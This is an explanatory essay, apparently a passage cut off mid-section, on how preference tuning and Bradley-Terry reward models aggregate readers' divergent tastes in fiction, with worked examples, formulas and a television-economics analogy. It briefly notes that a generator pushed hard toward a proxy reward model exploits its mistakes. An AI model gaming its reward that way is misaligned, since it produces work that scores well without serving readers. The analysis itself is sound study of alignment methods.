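# Why training on average ratings steers creative AI toward inoffensive middle-ground work

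## What is being averaged when a model is trained on readers' preferences?

Developers build a language model by adjusting a very large network until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of writing. The model can then continue a story, but it does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. All training after the model has learned to predict text is called post-training. One part of it is preference tuning, in which people, or other models standing in for them, judge the model's outputs, and training makes outputs of the favored kind more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

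Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers developed RLHF for problems whose goal is hard to write down. RLHF relies on people finding it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. It shapes both chat assistants and image generators. For example, image services such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request and use the customer's pick as training data.

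It is extremely hard to define what makes a poem or story good. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and compared the results, one in tidy couplets and the other in a looser rhyme. There is no factual answer to which poem is better, so a developer who wants to improve such poems has to rely on readers' opinions.

### From one prompt to one score

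Suppose a model is asked for a short story about a woman who goes back to her home town to sell her dead father's house. Before any reader sees a draft, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to imitate good responses to prompts. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the usual one. People who build story generators sometimes do much more training. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters on about 30 billion further tokens (word fragments) of story-related text, and then fine-tuned it. We will call the result of this stage the starting model.

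The starting model, or several models, then write drafts from the prompt. For their *StoryAlign* benchmark, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected four candidate stories for each premise and recorded one as chosen and three as rejected. Readers can rate each draft separately, say from 1 to 5, or pick the one they prefer from a pair, which is called a pairwise comparison. Developers mostly collect comparisons. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce the answer to a win and a loss before training. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. So the data normally don't distinguish a reader who adored one draft from a reader who found it slightly better.

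Some of these preferences do not come from readers. To train a story reward model, Xia and colleagues assembled about 100,000 pairs of stories. In some 6,000 pairs, both stories came from human writers on the Chinese site Douban, and the winner was the story with more readers. In about 30,000, the winner was a human story and the loser was a copy that a language model had deliberately damaged, for instance by spoiling the ending. In another 10,000 or so, models wrote both stories, and the winner was the one whose model had seen the human continuation. A language model picked the winner in the rest, which is about half. Lambert reports that most of the popular open datasets for preference tuning now also use a strong model's judgments, although the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

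From the pooled answers developers fit a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to give any output a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. The standard link between these scores and the recorded choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

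Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two stories written from the same prompt, $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every story's score leaves these probabilities the same.

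Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make readers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each pair contributes a loss of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, which is 0.31 when the reader's choice scores one point above the rejected work and 1.31 when it scores one point below. Training lowers the sum of these losses over all pairs from all readers.

### Training the generator to raise the score

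Once they have a score, developers train the generator against it. The generator writes stories, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the words of high-scoring stories more likely. For a prompt $x$, the aim is to find the generator $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and developers average this quantity over many prompts. The letter $y$ stands for a story, and $\pi$ assigns every possible story a probability. The first term is the expected reward: the mean score of the stories that the generator writes.

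The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ over the stories the generator writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the generator concentrates on stories that the starting model would seldom have produced. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the generator closer to the starting model. Conventions differ, however. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$, so in its formulas a larger $\beta$ means more drift.

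The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for readers, and a generator that training pushes hard enough toward a proxy will start to exploit its mistakes. How much the penalty holds back is easy to see from the exact solution of the objective, in which the probability of each story is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model writes two drafts equally often and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. When the trained generator writes one of these two drafts, it writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. Real training only approximates this solution, but a smaller $\beta$ still makes the higher-scoring draft more likely. Halpern and colleagues conclude that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the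 generator.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the recorded pairs to adjust the generator itself, raising the probability of the chosen story relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline for both. This still pools the readers' answers. The DPO loss comes from combining the Bradley-Terry formula with the objective above, and Lambert stresses that the method still learns a reward implicitly. A story's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the generator is to write it than the starting model was.

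### An average over readers and an average over outputs

"Average" refers to two different operations in this process, and arguments about bland machine writing often slide from one to the other.

A story's score, or mean reward, is the average of the values that all readers put on it. Developers usually don't calculate this average directly. Only one reader may have judged a given pair of drafts, and the judgments cover a tiny fraction of all possible stories, so the reward model has to generalize to other readers and stories. It combines readers' preferences during training, when every reader's answers affect the same parameters.

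The average depends on whether readers rated works or compared them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a model fitted to ratings by least squares converges on the mean rating. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons instead ranks works by their Borda score, the probability that a random reader prefers a work to a randomly drawn alternative.

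The average over outputs is the first term of the training objective. It is taken over the stories the generator writes for a prompt. Individual readers don't enter into it, because each story already has a single score. An average can't exceed its largest member, so without the drift penalty, the best possible generator for the house prompt would write the top-scoring story every time. The average doesn't reward variety, which survives only because the starting model had it and the penalty discourages losing it, or because several stories have nearly the same score.

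The average over readers therefore decides which stories score well, and the average over outputs decides how strongly the generator concentrates on them.

### What happens to disagreement

Give the house story some readers. They fall into two taste groups, a taste group being a set of readers who like roughly the same kind of work. Group A likes bleak fiction that leaves things unresolved, and group B likes farce. Among the drafts there are three to keep in mind:

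- The bleak story. The woman takes the first offer, never learns why her father stopped writing to her, and the last page is an inventory of his kitchen. Group A loves it and group B dislikes it.
- The farce. Three buyers hide in the house overnight, each hoping to scare off the others, and the father's parrot ends up running the auction. Group B loves it and group A dislikes it.
- The compromise story. She finds a box of unsent letters, forgives him, and keeps the front-door key. Both groups think it is all right.

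The bleak story and the farce are divisive works, which some readers rate very high and others very low. A compromise work is one that nearly all readers find acceptable but few would choose as their favorite.

If the two groups are the same size and every reader chooses between the bleak story and the farce, group A picks the first, group B picks the second, and the pooled result is an even split. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives the two stories equal scores. It would also give them equal scores if no reader had a preference and each one tossed a coin. The records do not include who made each choice, so the reward model cannot distinguish strong disagreement from indifference.

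Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for information like this, which affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most of them would rather see something other than details of the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority but greatly harms the students who needed to hear about it.

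This loss looks harmless on the usual reading of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which every story has one true quality, readers perceive it with some random error, and more readers mean less error. Halpern and colleagues describe this assumption as treating annotators (the people who supply the judgments) as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of a common truth. Some developers also replace split answers with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that developers often remove items on which annotators strongly disagree, or give them less weight. Removing such items may be sensible for a factual question, but in the house story example it would discard the comparison between the bleak story and the farce, which is the one that shows the two groups exist.

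Still, some disagreement is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues point to sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or made one up on the spot. In their own analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They give no estimate for stories, but a split vote on two drafts is weak evidence of two groups with different tastes until someone checks that the same readers choose the same way again.

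### Blandness, sameness and the claim

People who complain that machine-written fiction has gone flat may mean that individual works are bland, or that many outputs resemble one another. A bland work avoids whatever would put some readers off. A model can have either fault without the other. If it answered the house prompt with the bleak story a thousand times, its outputs would be identical but not bland. It could also write a thousand quite different stories that were all bland, each with a forgivable father and nothing to upset anybody.

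Sameness and inoffensiveness can have different causes. Averaging over outputs rewards a model for concentrating on whatever scores highest, so it can produce sameness even with a single reader or with readers who all agree. Averaging over readers can favor a work merely because few people object to it, but only if readers disagree. Evidence that a model's stories grew more alike after preference tuning therefore does not by itself show that they grew more inoffensive, and it is even weaker evidence that pooling readers' tastes was responsible.

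The claim is that pooling the judgments of readers with different tastes into one score, and then training a generator to raise that score, moves its writing toward compromise works and away from divisive ones. Halpern and colleagues give a version of it as a classic criticism of the voting rule that Bradley-Terry fitting resembles, which is that the rule can favor bland, broadly acceptable responses over distinctive ones that draw both strong support and strong opposition. Their analysis is a mathematical argument that assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each response any score, and it includes no test on fiction. For the claim to hold for actual stories, readers must differ in what they like, the averaging rule must score a compromise work above the divisive works it competes with, and training must shift the generator's output toward such compromises.

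## When does the highest average rating go to a compromise work?

Averaging does not by itself favor a compromise. Suppose half of all readers rate a farce 9 and the other half rate it 3. Its mean is 6, the same as that of a story every reader rates 6, because the spread of the ratings does not affect the mean. If the farce's admirers rated it 9.2 instead, it would average 6.1 and beat the other story.

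Something else therefore has to put the compromise ahead. Let a share $p$ of readers rate a divisive work $h$, let the rest rate it $l$, and let everyone rate the compromise $c$. The compromise has the higher mean when

$$(1-p)(c-l) > p(h-c)$$

The left side is what readers who dislike the divisive work gain by getting the compromise instead, and the right side is what the divisive work's admirers lose. If the two groups are the same size, the compromise gets the higher average rating when $c$ is above the midpoint between $h$ and $l$. The limits of the rating scale can put $c$ above that midpoint, and so can the way a reader's liking falls as a work moves away from their taste.

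### Ceilings and floors on the rating scale

If half the readers give the bleak story 10 and the other half give it 3, it averages 6.5 and loses to a story that everyone rates 7. But its admirers may have given it 10 only because the scale stops there. If they would have given it 14 on a longer scale, it would average 8.5 and win. The ten-point limit lowers each admirer's rating by four points but doesn't affect the compromise, because nobody would rate that above 10. The limit helps a compromise most when the compromise is good. With equal groups, a divisive work can beat a compromise rated 8 only if the readers who like it less still give it more than 6.

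The floor of the scale has the opposite effect. Suppose half the readers admire the bleak story and give it 10, and the other half would give it −4 if they could. Its true mean is 3, which is lower than that of a story everyone rates 5. On a scale that stops at 1, the bleak story averages 5.5 and wins. So a bounded scale helps the compromise when it cuts off more enthusiasm than disgust, and hurts it when it cuts off more disgust. Which of these happens with fiction depends on the readers, and a developer could get a rough idea by checking whether ratings pile up at the top or the bottom of the scale.

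These sums assume that one reader's 14 means the same as another's. So does any average of ratings, whether or not the ratings have a ceiling.

### How liking falls with distance on a line of taste

Economists have often modeled taste as a line. *The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005), a survey of the economics of broadcasting, describes a version that goes back to Hotelling (1929), in which each viewer has a favorite point on the line and each program has a point. For the house story, the line runs from the bleakest fiction on the left to the broadest farce on the right. Group A's favorite point is $-d$, group B's is $+d$, and the compromise story with the unsent letters is at 0. A reader's enjoyment of a story at point $x$ declines as the distance between $x$ and the reader's favorite point $t$ grows. Whether the compromise story gets the highest average rating depends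 on the shape of that decline.

Suppose first that dislike grows with the square of the distance, so that a reader values a story at $a - (x-t)^2$. Small mismatches hardly matter and large ones matter a great deal. To average this over readers, write $x - t$ as $(x - m) + (m - t)$, where $m$ is the mean of the readers' favorite points, and square it. The cross-term averages to zero, because readers' deviations from their own mean cancel out. That leaves

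$$\text{mean value} = a - (x-m)^2 - V$$

where $V$ is the variance of the readers' favorite points. $V$ lowers every story's score by the same amount, so the only thing a story can do to raise its score is move closer to $m$. The best story sits at the mean taste even when no reader is there. With $a = 10$ and the groups at −2 and +2, the compromise averages 6. The bleak story is worth 10 to group A and −6 to group B, so it averages 2. The groups can be any distance apart and the compromise still wins. Splitting the readers 55/45 in favor of farce only moves the best story from 0 to 0.2.

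The claim about averaging is true under this curve, but the curve requires dislike to keep accelerating. A reader who already finds one farce unbearable probably does not find a broader one several times worse, and a bounded scale couldn't record that difference anyway. If ratings stop at 1, group B's −6 becomes 1 and the bleak story averages 5.5, just below the compromise's 6. Moving the groups out to −2.2 and +2.2 lowers the compromise to about 5.2, so the bleak story, still at 5.5, has the higher average.

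If dislike grows in proportion to distance, a reader with taste $t$ gives a story at $x$ a rating of $a - |x-t|$. Moving a story slightly to the right raises the rating from each reader on its right by as much as it lowers the rating from each reader on its left. The average therefore rises as long as most readers are on the right, so the story with the highest average sits at the median taste. With two equal groups, every point between them ties. For example, if the groups are at −2 and +2 and $a = 10$, the bleak story at −2, the compromise at 0 and the farce at +2 all average 8. If 55% of readers prefer farce and 45% prefer the bleak story, the larger group's favorite has the highest average, with 8.2 for the farce, 8 for the compromise and 7.8 for the bleak story.

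A bell curve may be closer to how people rate things. Readers forgive a near miss, lose interest quickly after that, and beyond some distance rate everything about equally badly. Let a reader's liking be

$$e^{-(x-t)^2/2w^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect match, and the width $w$ is the distance at which it has dropped to 61% of that. With two equal groups at $-d$ and $+d$, the average liking for a story at $x$ is

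$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-(x-d)^2/2w^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-(x+d)^2/2w^2}$$

The slope of this average at $x = 0$ is zero, and its second derivative there has the sign of $d^2 - w^2$. The midpoint is therefore a local maximum if $d$ is smaller than $w$ and a local minimum if $d$ is larger. (At exactly $d = w$ it is still a maximum.) This is because, within $w$ of the bell curve's peak, each further step away lowers a reader's rating by more than the last one did, while beyond $w$ each step lowers it by less. If the groups are close together, a step from the compromise toward farce lowers group A's rating by more than it raises group B's. If they are far apart, group A already disliked the compromise, so its rating falls only a little, while group B's rises by more.

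With $w = 1$ and $d = 0.8$, the compromise has the highest average rating, 0.73, compared with 0.64 for either group's favorite. At $d = 2$, the compromise averages 0.14 and either favorite averages 0.50. If $d$ is still 2 but 55% of readers prefer farce, the farce averages 0.55 and the bleak story averages 0.45.

For other values of $d$, the highest-rated work falls between the midpoint and one extreme. At $d = 1.2$ the best position is about 1.0, a farce with a small concession to readers of bleak fiction. It scores 0.535, against 0.528 for the pure farce and 0.487 for the midpoint.

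The condition $d \le w$ holds exactly when each group likes the compromise at least 61% as much as its own favorite, which is easier to check than positions on an imaginary line. If the only choices are the three drafts, with no versions that lean toward one group, the compromise wins as long as that figure is above about 54%.

### The middle may be empty, crowded or bad

The two-group example assumes that both groups will find a story halfway between their tastes halfway decent, but it may be worse than that. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on teaching robots from human preferences, describes a person who would accept either aggressive or timid driving but not something in between, which could cause an accident. A story that is half inventory of a dead man's kitchen and half parrot auction may fail in a similar way, and it would then be a bad story regardless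 of how far apart the groups' tastes are. In the $d = 0.8$ example, the compromise leads by only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a modest loss of craft would cancel its lead.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the extremes get the highest average rating. Three equally large types of user rate a long, a medium and a short summary. The first type rates the long one 4, the medium one 1 and the short one 0. The second type rates the short one 4, the medium one 1 and the long one 0. The third type rates the medium one 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. They use the example to criticize DPO, which learns from comparisons and would favor the medium summary.

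Shirali and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in real answers. They used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and inferred how strongly each political group favored each answer from how often its members chose it. "Not at all likely" had the highest average. It was the first preference of Republicans, who made up 45% of the sample, and the second preference of the 7% with no stated leaning, although Democrats were the largest group at 48%. Opinions about cars are different from tastes in stories, and the strengths are estimates from a formula, but a plain average over a divided population can clearly favor one side's answer.

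Some rules favor compromise more than averaging does. A max-min rule, which chooses the work whose least satisfied group is best off, would choose the compromise in most of the examples above. Shirali and colleagues argue against such rules because comparisons don't provide the information they need. Adding a constant to all of one group's values leaves its comparisons unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but it can change the max-min choice. Suppose group A values the bleak story, the compromise and the farce at 9, 6 and 3, and group B values them at 3, 6 and 9. Max-min chooses the compromise. If we add 10 to all of group A's values, which no comparison could detect, group B is worse off with every story, so max-min chooses the farce. The order of the averages is the same in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of the groups' values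 (plus a constant) always keeps the same order when such constants are added. Weighting every user equally gives the average.

The proof relies on inferring how strongly people feel from their choice probabilities. If one group's members choose more consistently than another's, the formula assigns them stronger preferences, whether or not they care more.

How readers are distributed matters as much as how far apart they are. Two equal groups at −2 and +2 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With $w = 1$, a story at 0 averages 0.14 and a story at +2 averages 0.50. If readers' favorite points instead follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, most of them are near the middle, and the story at 0 averages 0.45 while the story at +2 averages 0.30. But it is hard to call the story at 0 a compromise work in this case, since more readers have their favorite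 point near 0 than near any other point.

A compromise work can also win when readers are split into many small groups. Taste in fiction has more than one dimension, since readers can differ over sentiment, pace, violence, fantasy and much else. Suppose there are ten equal groups, each at distance 2 from the center and all equally far from one another. Each group's favorite appeals strongly to only a tenth of readers and averages 0.11, while the work at the center averages 0.14. With five such groups, the favorites win, 0.21 to 0.14. In the ten-group case, readers find the central work barely acceptable at best, but it wins because every alternative has so little support.

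### Variety adds nothing to the score by itself

So far the question has been which single work scores highest. But a generator writes many stories for the same prompt, so it might please both groups by writing a bleak story half the time and a farce the other half.

The objective gives no credit for this. If $\bar r(y)$ is the mean reward of story $y$, the expected reward of a generator $\pi$ is

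$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\bar r(y)$$

which is linear in the probabilities $\pi(y)$. A half-and-half mix of two stories scores exactly halfway between them. Suppose $d = 0.8$ and each reader gets the bleak story or the farce at random. Half the time a reader gets the favorite, worth 1.0, and half the time the other one, worth 0.28. The average is 0.64, exactly what either story would score if everyone got it, and the compromise still beats it with 0.73. If each reader instead got the story written for his or her group, the average would be 1.0.

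The table shows average liking for two equal groups, with $w = 1$.

| Distance of each group from the middle | Compromise for everyone | One group's favorite for everyone | Both favorites, at random | Each favorite for its own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

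A standard reward model cannot account for the gain in the last column because its inputs do not include who is reading. A reader's taste can affect the score only through the prompt, if the reader thinks to ask for something bleak.

The drift penalty may not do much to stop the generator from concentrating on the top scorer. Suppose the starting model writes the bleak story, the farce and the compromise equally often. At $d = 0.8$ the compromise leads by 0.09, and under the exact solution of the training objective, the generator writes it 54% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 97% of the time with a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.02$. At $d = 2$, with 55% of readers in the farce group, the generator writes the farce 72% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.02$. In this last case the stories are nearly all alike but not bland, and almost half of the readers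 dislike them.

Developers who want both kinds of story have to change what they optimize. They could, for example, add credit for high variance among readers' ratings or keep the groups' rewards separate. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), a theoretical study of models retrained on selected samples of their own output, considers two rewards that take turns choosing the best of several candidates. With a single reward, the model would settle on one region of outputs, but with alternating rewards it keeps producing work in both. If neither reward scores the other's region highly, each region's share of the output approaches the share of rounds in which its reward did the choosing. Alternating preserves variety, but by the linear sum above it does not raise the average rating unless each reader can choose a story or the system learns whom it is writing for.

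Other researchers have tried to give the reward model the missing information about the reader. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a case in which some users want detailed answers and others want short ones. Its method uses a few of a person's choices to infer a hidden variable that summarizes their taste, then uses that variable to score outputs. It needs no demographic data, but it does need a record of which choices came from the same person. On language tasks with conflicting preferences, the reward models did 10–25% better than existing methods, mostly at predicting the judgments of particular users.

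*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) analyzes reward models trained on many users by splitting each user's reward into a part common to the population and a personal departure from it. The personal weights can be positive or negative, so a feature that raises one user's reward can lower another's. Setting every departure to zero leaves a single population score, and comparing this score with the full model shows how much the personal terms contribute. In principle, this comparison measures the distance between the table's pooled columns and its last column. But the paper's synthetic users judge text by preferences the researchers assigned to them, so results on them cannot show how large that distance is for fiction.

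### The same problem in broadcasting

Economists encountered this problem decades ago when they asked why television channels showed such similar programs. An advertiser-funded channel earns money according to how many people watch. Counting viewers amounts to rating programs on a two-point scale, watched or not watched. This is the most extreme form of the ceiling effect, because a viewer who loves a program counts as much as one who leaves it on while cooking.

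Anderson and Gabszewicz illustrate the earliest model, by Steiner (1952), with a case where 67% of viewers will watch only game shows and the rest will watch only sports. Two competing channels will both show game shows, because half of 67% is slightly more than 33%. A company that owned both channels would show one of each, since a second game show would only take viewers from its first. The program both competitors show is the majority's favorite rather than a compromise, and sports fans get nothing, as readers of bleak fiction did in the 55/45 example.

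Beebe (1977), in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*, gave counterexamples to Steiner's result. Anderson and Gabszewicz explain that Beebe objected to the idea that people switch off unless they get their first choice. If viewers have many different favorites but would all watch a game show when nothing else is on, a monopolist has no reason to show anything but the game show, while competing channels would offer different programs to draw viewers from one another. A single supplier therefore chooses the common-denominator program when viewers will settle for their second choice, but not when they would turn the set off.

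Noam (1987), in *A Public and Private-Choice Model of Broadcasting*, put programs on a line from low to high culture and assumed that viewers' favorite points follow a normal distribution, with most near the middle. Viewers watch only programs within a certain distance of their favorite point, and fewer watch as that distance grows. In this model, a single commercial channel chooses programs exactly at the center, as does a government channel that wants to please as many voters as possible. If advertisers pay more for richer viewers, whom Noam assumed to prefer higher culture, the commercial channel moves toward high culture, but by no more than one standard deviation.

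When there are several channels, however, they spread out. Two competing channels settle on opposite sides of the center, and Noam used this to dispute the common view that commercial television always converges on one lowest common denominator. In Hotelling's version, both channels sit at the same point in the middle, because viewers watch whichever channel is nearest, however far away it is, so a channel can move toward the center without losing anybody at the edge. Noam's viewers stop watching when nothing is close enough. In his simulation, one channel reached 30% of the population, two reached 56%, three reached 64% and ten reached 82%. These percentages depend on how wide a range of programs viewers will tolerate, which Noam chose for illustration, but most of the gain came from the first few extra channels.

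Wildman and Owen's *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry* reviews models in which advertiser-funded television is biased against programs with small audiences and programs that their viewers value intensely. Charging viewers directly greatly reduces the bias, because a price can reflect how much someone wants a program.

Like Noam's single channel, a generator trained on one score has one ranking for everybody. Scarcity kept television to a few channels, whereas a model can easily write a different story for each reader. But it has no signal of which reader wants which story.

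### When the claim is true and when it is false

When developers average readers' ratings, a compromise work gets the highest score if dislike grows faster and faster with distance from a reader's taste. If dislike levels off, the compromise can still win, provided the groups' tastes are close together. For example, if liking follows a bell curve and there are two equal groups, each group must like the compromise at least 61% as much as its own favorite. The compromise can also win if the rating scale's ceiling cuts off more enthusiasm than its floor cuts off disgust. It can also win if readers split into many small groups, though the winner may then be a work that nobody likes much.

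When readers form a few large groups that get little from work between their tastes, the highest average rating goes to work at or near one group's taste, usually the largest group's, rather than to a compromise. Training on that rating makes the generator's stories alike without making them inoffensive. If dislike grows in proportion to a work's distance from a reader's taste, and readers split into two equal groups, the compromise and each group's favorite get the same average rating.

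To find out which case applies to a set of stories, a developer would have to group readers by taste and compare how much each group likes the compromise with how much it likes its own favorite. Pooled ratings don't show this, because a story with an average rating of 6 may have pleased everyone a little or half the readers a lot.

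## What changes when readers compare two works instead of rating one?

The earlier conditions for a compromise to score highest apply to average ratings, but developers mostly collect comparisons, which record only which work won. In the ideal case, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks works by their Borda scores, or how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. This ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by average rating.

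### Why the scores follow win rates

Take one prompt and a pool of $n$ drafts, and let $P(a,b)$ be the share of readers who prefer draft $a$ to draft $b$. Suppose developers collect unlimited comparisons, sample every pair equally often and let the reward model give each draft any score $r$. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley-Terry probability that a draft beats a rival whose score is $t$ points lower. For each pair, training adds this to the loss:

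$$-P(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) \;-\; P(b,a)\,\log \sigma\big(r(b)-r(a)\big)$$

Raising $r(a)$ slightly changes this quantity at the rate $\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - P(a,b)$, which is the predicted chance that $a$ wins minus the actual chance. At the best fit, these rates must cancel out over all of $a$'s rivals:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a,b)$$

The right side is the number of rivals that $a$ beats, averaged over readers, and the left side is the number that the scores predict. Training therefore moves each draft's score until its predicted number of wins matches the actual number, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

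Now add ½ to both sides, for a draft's even contest with itself, and divide by $n$. The right side becomes the Borda score. The left side becomes $f(r(a))$, where

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} \sigma\big(t - r(b)\big)$$

Because this function is the same for every draft and increases with $t$, one draft has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score, as the theorem states.

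Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when training pools readers with hidden differences, the reward model ranks drafts by their Borda scores. Their proof also covers training with a small penalty on large scores. Without that penalty, a draft that won every comparison would have no finite score. Shirali and colleagues show that a similar result holds for DPO, which does not use a reward model. With enough data, DPO raises the probability of drafts, relative to the starting model, in the order of their Borda scores.

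Siththaranjan and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of three alternatives, which we can think of as stories. For the first story, 60% of readers value it at 10 and the rest at 0. For the second, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The mean values are 6, 2.8 and 2. A 60% majority prefers the first story to each of the others, and 90% prefer the second to the third. Yet the second story has the highest Borda score, at 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the first and 0.33 for the third.

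Solving the equations above for this case gives the three stories fitted scores of about 1.03, 1.17 and 0. With these scores, the model predicts that the first story beats the second 46% of the time, although 60% of readers prefer the first. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the fit matches only each story's total wins. The second story has more total wins than the first because it beats the third so reliably. It therefore gets the highest score, even though readers on average like the first story more and a majority prefers it.

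### What happens to strong love and strong hate

Another way to calculate the Borda score shows where the strength of feeling goes. Instead of drawing a rival and asking all readers about it, draw a reader and compare the work with all its rivals. For one reader, the chance that a work beats a random rival is the work's percentile in that reader's own ranking of the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues write this as

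$$\text{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

Here $u(a,z)$ is the value that reader $z$ puts on work $a$, and $F_z$ converts a value into a percentile, counting ties as half. The mean reward is the same expression without $F_z$.

A reader's contribution to a work's score is roughly the work's percentile in that reader's ranking of the pool, so it stays between about 0 and 1 however strongly the reader feels. The ceiling on a rating scale also limits enthusiasm, but only for readers who reach it, while percentiles compress both ends of every reader's range. If a reader's values for the pool follow a normal distribution, a work at the reader's average contributes 0.50. A work one standard deviation above the average contributes 0.84, two contribute 0.98 and three contribute 0.999, so adoring a work adds little more to its score than liking it.

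Suppose half the readers place a story three standard deviations above their average and the other half place it one below. Its mean is +1 and its Borda score is 0.58. A story that everyone places half a standard deviation above average has a lower mean, +0.5, but ranks higher by Borda score, at 0.69.

The compression also hides how strongly readers dislike a work, which can help a divisive one. A story that half the readers place at +1 and the other half at −3 has a mean of −1 and a Borda score of 0.42. A story that everyone places at −0.5 has a better mean but a Borda score of only 0.31. Whether comparisons favor an inoffensive work therefore depends on the rest of the pool. If everyone places it above the middle, comparisons favor it over a work that some readers love and others reject, but if everyone places it below the middle, they favor the divisive work.

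### A pool where the best works are divisive

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on an artificial pool. They do not apply it to art, but the example translates easily into stories. The stories are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A story below 0.8 is worth its position $a$ to every reader. A story at 0.8 or above is worth $2a$ to half the readers and nothing to the other half, so its mean is still $a$. The story at 1 therefore has the highest mean.

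A story's Borda score is the average of its scores from the two halves of the readers. For a story below 0.8, the half who love the divisive stories prefer it only to the stories below it, a share $a$ of the pool. The other half, who get nothing from the divisive stories, also prefer it to all of those, which adds 0.2, so its Borda score is $a + 0.1$. For a story above 0.8, the half who love it again prefer it to a share $a$ of the pool. The other half prefer every story below 0.8 to it and rate it equal to the other divisive stories, which counts as 0.1, so its Borda score is $(a+0.1)/2$.

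| Story's position | Who likes it | Mean value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | everyone, moderately | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 | everyone | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | half love it, half get nothing | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | half love it, half get nothing | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The divisive story, with a mean of 0.9, gets the same Borda score as a story worth 0.4 to everyone. Its admirers value it at 1.8, but they could value it at 180 without changing any comparison. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a standard preference model on this pool, its scores closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the means.

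Suppose more than half of readers love the divisive stories. By the same reasoning, the story at 0.9 overtakes the best of the universally liked stories only when more than 90% of readers love it. At that point its mean is 1.62, about twice the other story's.

The example is exaggerated because the readers who reject a divisive story rank it level with the worst story in the pool, the one at 0. Real readers who dislike farce would probably still prefer a good farce to an incoherent draft.

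### How the other drafts affect the winner

The house story shows the effect with fewer assumptions because it needs only each group's ranking, not values. Suppose the pool contains the bleak story, the farce, the compromise and $k$ ordinary drafts. Each group ranks its own favorite first, then the compromise, then the ordinary drafts, and the other group's favorite last.

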